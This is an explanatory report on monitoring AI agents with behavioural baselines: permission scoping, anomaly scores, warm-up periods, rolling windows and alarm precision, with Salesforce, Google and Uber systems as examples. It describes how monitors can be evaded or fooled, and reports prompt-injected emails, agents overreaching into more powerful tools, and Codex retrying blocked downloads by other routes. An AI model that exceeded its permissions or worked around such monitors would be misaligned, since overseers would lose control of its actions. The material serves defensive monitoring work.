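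A deployer can look up granted access in its settings and used access in its traces, but it has to estimate needed access, and the estimate depends on how finely it defines "needed". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several levels, including which tools the agent can see, whether the current step requires one of them, what the agent asks the tool to do and how much data comes back. For the cracked kettle, the shop's agent needed the refund tool for only one order and only $34. Permission to refund any order up to $100 covers the right tool but allows much more than the task required.

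Agents often use more than they need, so what an agent uses is an unreliable guide to what it needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gave eleven models tasks for which a less powerful tool was enough, and six of them chose a more powerful one over 30% of the time. Small open-weight models had some of the highest rates (65% for Qwen3-8B), so deployers of stronger models may see less of this. Observed use can also leave out systems and data that an agent needs only rarely.

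### An agent with 40 permissions

Suppose the shop grants its agent 40 permissions, and the agent uses six of them in its first month. It reads orders, delivery records and refund rules, queries the courier, issues refunds and sends messages. The 34 unused permissions include opening archived orders, changing delivery addresses and deleting customer accounts.

Early in the second month, the agent opens an archived order for the first time. The baseline doesn't yet include this seventh permission, but the agent may have a good reason to use it, such as a customer asking about a kettle with a three-year guarantee. A fraudster looking for old addresses could also be responsible. The trace may show which explanation is right. The activity looks fine if the agent opened one archived order after the customer quoted its number, but not if it opened 400.

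First uses like this may be common. Suppose the agent really needs 12 of the 34 unused permissions, each about twice a year at random times. It then has a 15% chance of using each one in a given month, so the shop should expect about two first uses in the second month even if nothing is wrong.

For the same reason, a month without use is weak evidence that an agent doesn't need a permission. If the agent needs it at random times, *k* times a year on average, the chance of seeing no use in *m* months is e^(−*km*/12). For a permission needed twice a year, that chance is 85% after one month, 61% after three months and 14% after a year. A permission needed only seasonally, such as for the Christmas rush, can go unused for most of a year.

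But the shop can tell from the record that removing all 34 would cause little disruption, because the agent handled 20,000 sessions without using any of them. If future sessions are similar, the shop can be 95% confident that the agent will need one of the 34 in fewer than about one session in 6,700, or three a month. The shop's staff could easily handle that many customers themselves.

The shop should therefore weigh a small inconvenience against the harm each permission could allow. It should immediately remove the permission to delete accounts, and it could keep the archive available with a manager's approval. Parkinson and colleagues propose that software should suggest removing unused permissions and permanently approving often-requested ones, but that the owner should decide. They point out that repeated use is evidence that the agent needs a permission, but not that it can safely hold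 it permanently.

Removing permissions can also backfire. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* found that agents turned to more powerful tools much more often after a tool failed. If the shop blocks the archive but leaves a tool that can run any database query, the agent may use that tool to get the same order, so it makes sense to remove the broadest permissions first.

Instead of removing a permission, the shop could grant it only for as long as the agent needs it. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests measuring the difference by counting the permissions an agent holds but doesn't need at each step, then adding up the counts. In its example, an agent reads a file, changes a setting and then sends a message, and each step needs a different permission. If the agent holds all three permissions throughout, it has two it doesn't need at each step, so the total is six. If it gets each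 permission when first needed and then keeps it, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If each permission expires after its step, the total is zero.

Yu and colleagues also tested a small model on a simulated email task, in which a malicious message contained an instruction to send a second email after the approved one. The second email went out in all nine runs where the agent kept its permission to send, and in none of the three where the permission had expired. The test covered one task, and the researchers specified in advance what each step needed. Deployers usually can't do that, because the agent chooses its own steps.

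### What a deployer can measure

The shop can compare several features of access with the agent's past. The values here are invented:

| Feature | Usual | Unusual | Possible harmless reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | Orders, deliveries, refund rules, payments | Staff directory | The shop moved its refund rules there |
| Records read | One customer per session | 5,000 of 50,000 customers | A product recall |
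| Fields read | Name, address, order | Date of birth | A customer asked to correct it |
| Hours | Mostly 8 a.m. to 10 p.m. | A burst at 4 a.m. | A delayed batch of emails |
| Destinations | The customer's own address | An unfamiliar outside address | A new courier |
| Failed attempts | Two refusals per 1,000 calls | 40 refusals in one session | An expired password |

The shop should track both the number of records an agent accesses and their share of the total. Fifty customer records are only 0.1% of 50,000, but 50 staff records could cover almost the whole company. A limit based only on the number of records would tend to miss an agent accessing most of a small table, and small tables may hold the most sensitive data.

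Fields are harder to measure. If the database tool always returns a customer's entire record, the agent receives the date of birth in every session, and the field will look routine even though the agent never needed it. The shop would have to make the tool return only the requested fields before tracking fields became useful.

New systems and destinations can produce many false alarms. *Exposed by Design* (2026) checked Model Context Protocol (MCP) tool servers on the public internet. Of 464 servers, 193 (41.6%) were unreachable about three days later, and many appeared to be temporary. A company's own servers are probably more stable, but counting services rather than network addresses would still help, because a familiar service at a new address wouldn't look like a new system.

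An agent's granted access can also change without the deployer doing anything. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), almost all applications that connect agents to MCP servers automatically enable any tool a server adds. If a supplier adds a tool for deleting repositories, the agent can use it immediately. The deployer should therefore save a dated copy of the tool list. When an agent uses a tool for the first time, the deployer can then check whether the tool is new or was already available.

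### Borrowed permissions and the agent's own

An agent that works through an employee's account usually inherits far more access than the employee uses. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* covers 2.4 million workers with 3.6 billion permissions, or about 1,500 each. Over 90 days, workers used 4% of these, or about 60 each. Oso sells software for managing permissions, and its figures describe people rather than agents, but they suggest how much unused access an agent might inherit.

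The features also become less reliable when an agent borrows a person's login. Suppose the returns manager opens the supplier contracts every Monday. If an agent using the manager's login opens them for the first time on Tuesday, the access won't look new for that account. If the agent works overnight, the manager will appear to have started working at 3 a.m.

An agent with its own permissions has a cleaner history, and the deployer can give it much less access. But anyone who can give the agent instructions may be able to use that access. A trainee who isn't allowed to open the customer database could ask the agent to look something up there, and the lookup would be normal for the agent. To notice this, the shop would have to record who made the request and check what that person is allowed to see.

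Some tool servers do not keep the two arrangements separate. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) describes earlier research that found servers commonly reuse a saved authorization for later calls, regardless of who makes them. An agent working for the trainee might then read data with the permissions of the manager who used the server earlier. Neither the agent's permission list nor the trainee's would show this possibility.

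### How much excess access do agents have?

The best academic evidence covers public tools and add-ons for agents. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classified 177,436 public MCP tools. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of downloads. Tools that change something, rather than only reading or analysing it, grew from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser, made up 14% of tools but 45% of downloads. A deployer can learn little from the name of such a tool about which systems the agent used through it. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, because an agent may never call a tool that was downloaded.

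In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that users add to an agent. A skill adds no permissions but can direct the agent to use those the agent already has. Of 6,309 skills from two online marketplaces, half appeared able to open a shell, a program that runs typed commands. About 31% appeared able to send data over the network, and 13% to reach credentials. A skill's author can list tools that the agent may use without asking. Only 770 of the skills had such a list, and 59% of those lists understated what the skill could do.

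The researchers also ran nearly all the skills once in an isolated environment, where about one in twelve opened a shell. The gap between half and one in twelve may overstate how much access goes unused, because one run covers only part of what a skill can do. The researchers did comparison runs for a smaller group, and a shell also opened in every one of those, so they couldn't tell whether the skill or the agent had opened it.

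A skill may need all the access it has. One that runs tests, for example, needs a shell. *SkillScope* (2026) looked for actions that went beyond what a skill's job required and confirmed them in 6,590 of 68,312 skills, or just under 10%. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) found network functions in the code of 56% of 2,562 MCP servers and functions for controlling the computer itself in 48%. Those figures don't measure excess access, because some servers need these functions to work, as a weather service needs the network.

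None of these studies compares the access companies granted their agents with the access the agents used, so they can't show how much of a typical agent's access is excess. There are good reasons to expect that much of it is. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that an agent typically has the same access to all its tools whether or not the task requires them. *MCP-38* (2026) adds that permissions accumulate as servers gain features, because nobody removes the old permissions when a feature is retired.

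Agents that nobody uses any more have the most obvious excess access, because they use none of what they were granted. Pogorelec (2026), in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, reports that dormant agents keep their credentials and system access. A deployer can find these agents by looking for active credentials with no recent traces. They are also unusually easy to monitor, because any activity is a departure from their baseline. Some quiet agents have a purpose, such as preparing the annual accounts, so the deployer should ask the owner before deleting one. Suspending its credentials in the meantime would be safer than leaving them active.

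### Why coding agents look like intruders

To fix a bug, a coding agent may open a shell, read configuration files, download software and use passwords or access keys. Intruders do the same things when they explore a computer and steal from it. Security companies wrote many of their detection rules before agents existed, when this behaviour was a better sign of an attack.

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines a week of data from Windows computers in June 2026. Counted by number of machines, 56% of the agent-linked hits on blocking rules involved rules about credentials, and 29% involved rules about running programs. The most common credential rule detects programs that decrypt login data stored by a browser. A popular add-on for coding agents did this to automate a browser session. Sophos considers the activity almost certainly harmless but says blocking it was correct.

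In another case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download the Python programming language from its official website. Sophos blocked the first method, which used a Windows utility that attackers often misuse. Codex tried several variations, then switched to a different utility, which Sophos also blocked. Switching methods after a failure used to suggest a human attacker rather than a simple script, but coding agents can do it too. A run of failed attempts is therefore weaker evidence of an attack for a coding agent than for the shop's refund agent.

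The finding that 94.1% of AI-related alerts are noise comes from Intezer's *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*. Intezer, which sells automated alert investigation, reviewed about 16.9 million security alerts, of which about 73,000 (0.43%) were related to AI. The monthly number of AI-related alerts rose 685% between February and June 2026, which is nearly an eightfold increase. Intezer divided the alerts into three categories:

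| Category | Intezer's definition | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Legitimate activity that triggered a rule written before AI agents existed | 94.1% | 69,000 |
| Risk | A genuine exposure without a compromise, such as an agent running with its permission prompts turned off | 5.8% | 4,200 |
| Real attack | A confirmed compromise | 0.02% | 15 |

None of the confirmed attacks came from a company's own agent. Intezer's main example is a phishing campaign that used the names of AI companies, so some of the 73,000 alerts had nothing to do with agents' behaviour. The categories also overlap. Intezer's discussion of real attacks includes a coding agent that copied secrets from a computer's memory, while its discussion of risks includes one that exported every password stored on a Mac. Intezer classed only about 15 alerts as real attacks, so classifying a few alerts differently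 could change that share considerably. The 685% increase doesn't show that agents behaved worse, because Intezer doesn't say how many more agents its customers were running.

Attacks make up a much larger share of the cases that reach human analysts. Sophos reviewed 86 cases that its staff had tagged over 12 months as involving AI and confirmed 34 (40%) as hostile. Another 25 were harmless developer tools, and the rest mentioned AI only incidentally. Earlier screening had probably removed most of the harmless or irrelevant cases.

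CrowdStrike (2026) also reports that agents are adding to security teams' work, but its figure is hard to interpret because two accounts of it differ. In one, agents trigger 2.5 times as many leads for investigation as manual activity does, while in the other, which is from CrowdStrike, the leads from agents grew 2.5 times as fast.

### The risk of silencing the alarms

A company tired of these alarms might tell its security software to ignore everything a coding agent does. By Intezer's figures, this could remove 941 false alarms per 1,000 AI-related alerts, but also hide 58 genuine risks. It would also give attackers a reason to work through the agent. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes malware on a customer's computer that tried to turn the user's coding agent against them. If such an attack succeeded, the harmful actions would come from a legitimate program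 that the company had told its security software to ignore.

Silencing individual rules is safer, but how much safer depends on the rule. Among the noisiest rules in Intezer's data, between 77% and 99% of alerts were harmless, so silencing one of these rules would hide between about 10 and 230 alerts that deserved attention in every 1,000. One rule's alerts were harmless only 37% of the time, largely because it detected agents running with their permission prompts turned off. Lowering an alert's priority instead of silencing it is also risky. Intezer's *Alert fatigue is costing you* reports that nearly 1% of confirmed incidents, and nearly 2% of those on individual computers, began as alerts labelled low-severity or informational.

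Exceptions to detection rules work best when they are narrow. Intezer found that the genuine installer for Anthropic's desktop app set off ransomware alarms at several companies. A company could check the installer's digital signature and exempt it without exempting anything the agent does later. Sophos has similarly adjusted an old rule that was triggered by the way agents format commands. But it argues that rules against riskier actions, such as decrypting browser credentials, should still trigger no matter who or what performs them.

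Intezer also recommends running coding agents in an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine, with restricted access. An agent could then open shells and install software without having access to an employee's saved passwords. An organization could relax its rules inside that environment and keep them strict elsewhere.

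## How is a baseline built and kept up to date?

To build a baseline, a deployer chooses quantities to measure, collects a history of ordinary sessions and picks a rule for scoring new sessions against that history. The deployer then has to keep the history up to date, because the agent's work, tools and model will all change.

The right quantities to track depend on the agent's job. *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, suggests tracking outgoing emails and lookups across different customers for a support agent, commits and commands for a coding agent, and database queries for a data analysis agent. One set of limits for all three would raise false alarms for some and miss real problems in others.

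### Scoring one session

Suppose the shop has an agent that checks delivery addresses and reads an average of 12 customer records per session, with a standard deviation of 4. If it reads 60 in one session, that session is (60 − 12) / 4 = 12 standard deviations above the mean. This number is called the z-score. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most one session in 144 can be that far from the mean, so the shop should look into it.

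Another of the shop's agents answers questions from staff. Its typical session also reads 12 records, but some questions cover a whole product line, and one session in a hundred reads more than 90. For this agent, 60 reads are unremarkable. If the logarithms of its read counts follow a bell curve, about 3% of its sessions read at least 60 records.

Z-scores work badly for an agent with such a skewed history. The mean would be about 17.5 reads and the standard deviation about 18.5, so an alarm set three standard deviations above the mean would go off above 73 reads. That would happen in about 370 of 20,000 sessions, compared with about 27 if the counts themselves followed a bell curve.

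Percentiles avoid this problem. An alarm at the 99.9th percentile goes off for about 20 sessions in 20,000, whatever the shape of the distribution. But percentiles can't distinguish between values above the highest in the history, so 300 reads and 30,000 reads would look equally odd. The shop also needs some measure of distance from normal to decide which session to investigate first.

Percentiles are also less affected when the history already contains an attack. Suppose the address-checking agent has 1,000 sessions on record, and in one of them a thief used it to read 5,000 customer records. That session raises the standard deviation from 4 to about 158. A new session with 60 reads would then score 0.3 instead of 12, and even one with 400 reads would score only 2.4. The 99th percentile would barely move. Whichever score the shop uses, it should delete confirmed attacks from the history.

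Agents that never vary cause a different problem. Salesforce's *Forensic Behavioral Analysis* describes a fictitious employee who usually views about 99 rows of data a day, with a standard deviation of about 36, and one day views 4,151, which gives a z-score of 111. But a z-score can't be calculated when the standard deviation is zero, and Salesforce's sample code gives a score of zero to any account whose daily total has never changed. An agent that reads exactly 200 rows every night could therefore read 4,000 without setting off this alarm. Few people are that regular, but a scheduled agent could easily be. Setting a minimum standard deviation would fix this.

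### How Salesforce monitors 12,000 agents

Salesforce's customers build their own agents on its Agentforce platform, so the company has to monitor thousands of agents it didn't design. In *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, a March conference talk, Rittinghouse and Huang (2026) described how Salesforce's security data scientists do this. Most of the published detail comes from a third-party summary of the transcript, which has the same title as the talk.

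The system covers about 1.8 million prompts a day, more than 12,000 active agents and 55,000 customer organizations. It produces fewer than 30 alerts a day that need investigation. On average, an agent receives up to 150 prompts a day and sets off an alert less than once in 400 days.

That low number is partly a choice, since the speakers advised adjusting the detection settings until they produce the desired volume of alerts. Almost any detector can be limited to 30 alerts a day if its threshold is set high enough. The figure means a small team can keep up with the alerts, but it doesn't measure how many of them are right or how much harm goes unnoticed.

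Salesforce builds its baselines from records of what the agents do. It doesn't read the prompts, because they are its customers' data. Some of its measures concern the amount of data, such as the number of database calls in a session and the share of available data the agent reads. Others concern sensitivity, such as whether a field contains personal information and how rarely agents open it. The software updates each baseline daily and scores new sessions by how many standard deviations they are from it.

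The team also tried scoring the complexity of each database query, because they expected that a thief would need complex queries to extract data. They abandoned this because agents write their own queries, so the score mostly reflected how a customer had designed its agent. Simple counts of calls and of access to sensitive data worked better and took far less effort. For agents that analyse data, AWS suggests tracking queries that combine several tables, and that measure could have the same weakness.

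Salesforce chose a simple scoring method so that its alerts could be explained, accepting that a more complex method might be more accurate. After an alert, a language model receives the session's measurements and explains in plain English why the session looks odd. It can do this faithfully when the score is a distance from an average, but would struggle to explain the output of a deep neural network. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) found standard anomaly detection techniques insufficient for judging agents' plans, because they miss the context and structure that make a plan valid. The two findings are compatible, since a count of records can reveal bulk theft even if it doesn't show whether the agent's steps made sense.

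As of March, the system's main weakness was that it was slow. The software built baselines overnight and scored sessions in batches, so an alert came 12 to 24 hours after the event. An agent issuing 300 improper refunds an hour would issue at least 3,600 before the alert. Salesforce planned to score sessions while they were still running and to end the most extreme ones automatically, but only after testing the system against attacks simulated by its own staff.

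AWS recommends automatically isolating an agent within minutes when it shows a severe anomaly. Software first saves the agent's memory and open sessions for investigators, then revokes its credentials so that no one can restart it with the same permissions, and then warns any programs that depend on the agent. Automatic isolation makes a false alarm more disruptive, since it would stop an agent that was doing its job.

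### Are three unusual scores at once nearly impossible?

Salesforce compares each session with the history of the user, the agent and the customer's organization, and combines the results. According to *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, adding the agent's history to the user's substantially reduced false alarms, because an agent's job is narrower than a person's.

*Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents*, a page on the same website as the summary, makes the stronger claim that an anomaly at all three levels is "statistically near-impossible by chance". This is the website's wording, and the speakers may not have put it so strongly.

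The claim would be reasonable if the three scores were independent. If each level flags 1% of ordinary sessions, all three would flag a given ordinary session with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. An organization with 20,000 sessions a month would see this about once every four years.

But the three levels share data. A session that reads 5,000 records counts towards the totals for the user, the agent and the organization. Suppose that when a session is unusual for the agent, there is a 50% chance it is also unusual for the user, and if so, a 50% chance it is unusual for the organization too. All three levels would then flag one ordinary session in 400, or 50 a month. At a company with one agent and one user, the three levels would have identical histories and scores, so the company would get 200 triple anomalies a month, as many as from one level alone.

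Harmless events can also raise all three scores at once. At the end of a quarter, for example, a sales manager asks for more reports and the reporting agent reads more data to write them, while every other agent in the company is also reading more data.

A deployer can count how often all three scores were high in past sessions that turned out to be harmless, and use that rate instead of one in a million. It then doesn't have to guess how strongly the scores are related. This requires plenty of history, because even at a rate of one in 400, a month of 1,000 sessions would contain only two or three examples.

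Combining levels is still useful, mostly because one level can explain an oddity at another. The effect depends on the rule. In this invented example, each number is a z-score:

| Session | User | Agent | Organization | Any score above 3 | All scores above 3 | Total above 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new employee requests a routine sales report | 8 | 0 | 0 | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
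| A support agent reads salaries for the payroll manager | 0 | 12 | 0 | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| An agent copies the whole customer database | 5 | 6 | 4 | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |

Requiring all three scores to be high avoids a false alarm about the new employee, but it also misses the support agent, which should not be reading salaries even if the payroll manager does. Adding the scores works best in this example, but it could also fail if the numbers were slightly different. Salesforce's published advice on log analysis recommends combining several warnings about one account, such as a jump in rows viewed and a first visit to a new type of record, in a weighted sum that each company adjusts to its own circumstances. Those warnings also overlap, so adding them counts some of the same evidence twice.

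### Letting a model read the unusual sessions

A distance score can show that a session is unusual, but not whether there was a good reason for it. Google's Agent Anomaly Detection tries to determine this by having a language model read the session. If each review cost as much as the session itself, reviewing all of the shop's 20,000 monthly sessions would double its $1,200 bill, while reviewing 1% of them would add $12.

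Google therefore uses layers of analysis, starting with statistical checks and small machine-learning models that scan all the traffic and pick out unusual sessions. A larger model then examines those sessions and gives a verdict with an explanation. Google Cloud also lists a deeper analysis of individual tool calls and their inputs. Each finding comes with a severity level. Google Cloud's technical reference also includes a confidence score from 0 to 1 for how likely the session is to contain a true anomaly, whereas a z-score measures only how unusual something is.

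*Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a tool for listing a company's inventory. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly, starting each time where the last list ended, until it has retrieved the entire catalogue. This may cause no error and break no rule, but with 20,000 items the agent would make 200 calls, which a statistical check could easily detect. The model could then check the conversation for a reason the user wanted the whole catalogue, such as a stock audit. A competitor who invented a plausible reason might still avoid detection.

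The model can also compare the session with the agent's instructions, which a baseline can't do. Google's categories include agents that abandon their assigned role. But the model examines only the sessions that the statistical checks select. If the shop's agent has refunded undamaged goods since its first day, those sessions look ordinary and the model may never receive them. If the checks pick out 40% of attacks, even a perfect model can't catch more than 40%. A deployer could reduce this problem by sending the model a small random sample of the remaining sessions.

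Google's newest detector looks for agents that waste tokens, for example by repeatedly rewriting an answer without going back to the source material. In a test on simulated reviews of legal documents, the share of deliberately wasteful sessions caught rose from 29% to 76%, with no additional false alarms about demanding but legitimate work (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google previews a tool to catch AI assistants running up your bills*). The detector adds new warning signs and a review by a model, so the result doesn't show which made the difference. Real users may also waste tokens in ways that the simulation didn't include.

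This detector runs about two minutes behind the conversation. In that time, the agent issuing 300 improper refunds an hour would issue about ten, compared with at least 3,600 during Salesforce's delay. Someone would still have to notice the finding and act on it. Google's speed and explanations also come with less privacy, because its product requires the text of prompts and responses, which Salesforce chose not to read.

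Uber has a similar arrangement, but without the statistics. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it covers more than 10,000 agent sessions a day. An inexpensive model prompt screens every event for suspicious signs, such as requests involving passwords, and passes anything doubtful to a more thorough model, which can read a tool's source code and check company policies as it investigates. The screening looks for suspicious content, not departures from an agent's history, so it works on an agent's first day. But it could miss a burst of 300 ordinary refunds, since no single refund looks suspicious.

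### What to do with a new agent

For a system that relies on history, Salesforce's team recommends a 14-day warm-up period, during which security staff should expect many false alarms. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* advises collecting data for two to four weeks. Neither figure seems to come from a published experiment, and *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents* notes that no study has worked out the best length for different kinds of agent.

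If an alarm goes off whenever a session exceeds every earlier one, false alarms are most frequent at the start, when there are few earlier sessions to exceed. If the agent isn't changing, session number *n* has a 1/*n* chance of setting a new record. Not counting the first session, the shop should expect about 6.5 records in the first 1,000 sessions, including about 2.6 in the first 20. If it tracks six unrelated quantities, it should expect about 16 alarms in those first 20 sessions.

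A warm-up period should therefore depend on the number of sessions as well as the number of days. After 300 sessions, the history has a 95% chance of including at least one session from the true top 1%. With fewer, the shop can hardly estimate the 99th percentile. Its customer service agent gets through 300 sessions in half a day, while an agent that writes a weekly report would need almost six years. But half a day is too short for the busy agent because it doesn't include a night or a weekend. Two weeks would include 14 nights and two weekends. For the weekly agent, statistics may never be much use, and the shop would do better to have someone read the traces.

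Alarms from new agents can also outnumber the rest. Suppose a platform has 12,000 agents, and the average agent lasts a year. About 33 new ones would start each day, and if each set off one false alarm during its warm-up, those alone would exceed Salesforce's 30 alerts a day. The team advises telling analysts that these alerts come from new agents, so that the analysts don't lose trust in the system.

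Ignoring the alerts for two weeks would be risky, because a new agent may have untested instructions and too many permissions. In the meantime, the shop can set fixed limits, such as 40 refunds an hour, and start the agent with narrow permissions. Detecting known attacks doesn't require any history either. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google runs its anomaly detector alongside a separate product that looks for recognized signs of malicious activity, such as connections to known malicious addresses.

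The shop could also borrow another agent's history. If the new agent is a copy of an existing one, the existing agent's sessions are a good substitute from the first day. This is the only practical option for agents that last for minutes because, as Exabeam points out, they end before they can build a baseline. The average of all the company's agents is a weaker substitute, because an agent that sends invoices has little in common with one that fixes code. Data from other organizations' agents with the same job might be a better match, if those organizations shared it.

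Someone should read a sample of the sessions before the warm-up ends, because anything the agent did wrong in those two weeks will otherwise be treated as normal.

### How much history to keep

Organizations usually keep a baseline current with a rolling window, which includes the most recent days and drops older ones. AWS recommends weekly windows for agents that developers are still changing, and monthly or longer ones for stable agents. It warns that every day will eventually look abnormal against a baseline frozen at launch.

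A short window adapts quickly to bad changes as well as good ones. Suppose the shop's agent passes 10% of complaints to a person. New products keep appearing that its refund rules don't cover, so the share grows by 3% each week, to 10.3%, then 10.6%, and reaches about 47% after a year. The shop compares each week's average with the average over its window and raises an alarm if the new figure is at least 20% higher.

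Now suppose instead that the shop gives the agent a tool for checking loyalty points, and its average number of tool calls per turn jumps from 4 to 6. This is a legitimate change, so every alarm about it is a nuisance. The same rule would give these results:

| Window | Slow rise in complaints passed on | Legitimate jump in tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Previous week | No alarm, ever | 1 week of alarms |
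| Previous 4 weeks | No alarm, ever | 3 weeks of alarms |
| Previous 13 weeks | First alarm in week 10 | 7 weeks of alarms |

With the one-week window, each week is only 3% worse than the baseline, however high the share has risen. With the four-week window, the gap never exceeds 8%. The 13-week window detects the problem when the share has reached 13.4%, but it also produces seven weeks of pointless alarms about the new tool. A lower threshold would help detect the slow rise with the shorter windows, but it would also trigger more alarms about ordinary variation.

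No single window length works for both. The shop could use a short window for its daily alarms and compare the agent's behaviour once a month with a fixed reference period that someone has checked. AWS's objection to frozen baselines is much weaker here, because a person reviews one comparison a month and can take known changes into account.

Neither window accounts well for seasonal changes. A 13-week window in December contains mostly autumn, so the Christmas rush will look abnormal. Salesforce's advice on log analysis recommends long histories that include cycles such as busy quarter-ends and quiet weekends. A company could compare this December with last December, but its agent may have changed models more than once since then. Comparing rates per session helps, because more customers at Christmas mean more refunds in total but not necessarily more refunds per session.

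When the shop finds drift, it has to work out the cause. AWS distinguishes between changes in the requests an agent receives, changes in the right response to a request, and a decline in the quality of the agent's work. The share of complaints passed to a person could rise for any of these reasons. Customers might be sending more complicated complaints, the shop might have started requiring a person to approve refunds on kettles, or the agent might have got worse at reading delivery records. The shop would want to fix the last of these, but for the other two it might only need to update the baseline.

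### When to start again

Some changes are so large that a rolling window will take too long to reflect the new behaviour, so the deployer should discard the old history. Salesforce recommends considering this when an employee changes roles. For an agent, the equivalent is a new model, new instructions or a new tool.

Restarting everything after each change would be a mistake. With a 14-day warm-up, an agent whose instructions change every week would never have a working baseline. Most changes affect only some of the quantities, so the shop can restart those and keep the rest:

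| Change | Restart | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Tokens, running time, order of tool calls | Systems used, customer records read, refund amounts |
| New tool for loyalty points | Number and order of tool calls | Refund amounts, customer records read |
| Refund limit raised from $100 to $250 | Refund amounts | Systems used, tokens, running time |

A new model has no obvious need to read more customer records to handle the same complaints. If it reads three per session where the old model read one, the shop should find out why before accepting three as normal. Restarting the baseline from scratch would delete the old figure and hide the change.

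The shop can avoid much of the warm-up by testing the new version before it takes over. If a randomly chosen 10% of sessions go to the new version, it will handle about 67 a day and reach 300 in under five days. The old version handles the same kinds of complaint on the same days, so a busy week affects both. If the new version reads more records or issues larger refunds than the old one, the change of version is probably the cause. Five days won't include every rare situation, so the shop should keep its fixed limits.

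It helps to record the date of every change next to the measurements, and AWS recommends showing both on the same dashboard. If tokens per session rise by half on the day the shop installs a new model, the model is the obvious explanation. If the same rise occurs on a day with no recorded change, the shop should investigate rather than restart the baseline, because the model provider may have altered the model or an attacker may have edited the agent's instructions. Only an approved change should trigger a restart. Otherwise an attacker who edits the instructions would also erase the history that could expose the edit.

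The detector can change too. If Google updates the model that reviews unusual sessions, the number of findings could rise or fall even if every agent behaves as before. Li and colleagues describe how Uber's team reduces this risk by keeping the versions of its detector's models and prompts fixed, and by rerunning a standard set of attacks and harmless tasks before any update. A deployer that scores sessions with simple statistics can rescore last month's sessions under the new settings and compare the alarms. Google is developing a feature that will let customers write their own detectors in plain language and test them on past traffic.

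## How often are the alarms right, and what do baselines miss?

Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms, because the harm it is meant to detect is rare. The share of its alarms that are correct, called its precision, depends on the detection rate (the share of harmful sessions that trigger an alarm), the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless sessions that trigger one) and the base rate (the share of all sessions that are harmful).

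### An accurate detector that is usually wrong

Suppose criminals take over two of the shop's 20,000 sessions in a month, a base rate of one in 10,000. The shop's detector flags 99% of harmful sessions and 1% of harmless ones. On average, it will flag about two harmful sessions and 200 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its alarms will be right.

For a base rate *b*, a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the general formula is:

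precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) used this formula, a form of Bayes' theorem, to argue that false alarms are what limits a security detector's usefulness. The base-rate fallacy is people's tendency to overlook the base rate when they judge such probabilities by intuition. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test as accurate as the shop's detector and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only a 1% chance of being ill.

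Axelsson then imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. If the detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms are right. Cutting the detection rate to 70% lowers that share only to 58%. But if the detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless record in 1,000, only 2% of its alarms are right.

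The same pattern holds for agents. With a detection rate of 99%, precision would be:

| Harmful sessions | 1% false-alarm rate | 0.1% false-alarm rate | 0.01% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

Several of the detectors that Axelsson reviewed had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high for his example, although some that learned from system calls came close to the rate he required. Google's Facade, at a reported 0.0003% per event, would easily meet that requirement. These rates are comparable only if they are measured over the same unit, such as a call or a session. If a typical session has seven tool calls, a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per call would give the shop about 14 false alarms a month, while 0.01% per session would give it two.

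Precision also depends on what counts as a correct alarm. Intezer's figures for AI-related alerts imply a precision of about 6% if genuine risks count, but only 0.02% if only confirmed attacks do.

### Whether low precision is worth paying for

A precision of 1% may still be acceptable. If each of the shop's 202 alarms takes five minutes to check, checking them all takes 17 hours a month and costs about $500 at $30 an hour. If each takeover would otherwise cost $5,000, preventing just one saves about ten times the cost of the checks.

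That assumes the analyst checks the 200th false alarm as carefully as the first. An analyst who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 99% of the time, which encourages carelessness. Axelsson expected operators to soon learn to ignore such a detector, even if they had time to investigate every alarm. He based this on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most operators stop trusting a device if half its alarms are false. He had no experiments from computer security to draw on.

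A second check can greatly improve precision. If the shop passes the 202 flagged sessions to another detector that is just as accurate and whose mistakes are independent of the first's, about two harmful and two harmless sessions remain, and precision rises to about 50%. The layered checks at Google and Uber can help in the same way. But the benefit shrinks if both detectors wrongly flag the same sessions. If the second detector wrongly flags 30% of the first one's false alarms, about 60 false alarms remain and precision is only 3%.

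### What a low alert count leaves open

A low alert count, such as Salesforce's, doesn't show how much harm a detector catches. If two detectors each flag ten of the shop's sessions, one may have caught both takeovers and the other neither.

If one session in 10,000 is harmful, 99.99% of unflagged sessions would be harmless even if the detector never caught anything, so a high percentage doesn't show that the detector works. Axelsson's equations give the same result for his network, where the absence of an alarm looks reassuring at almost any detection rate.

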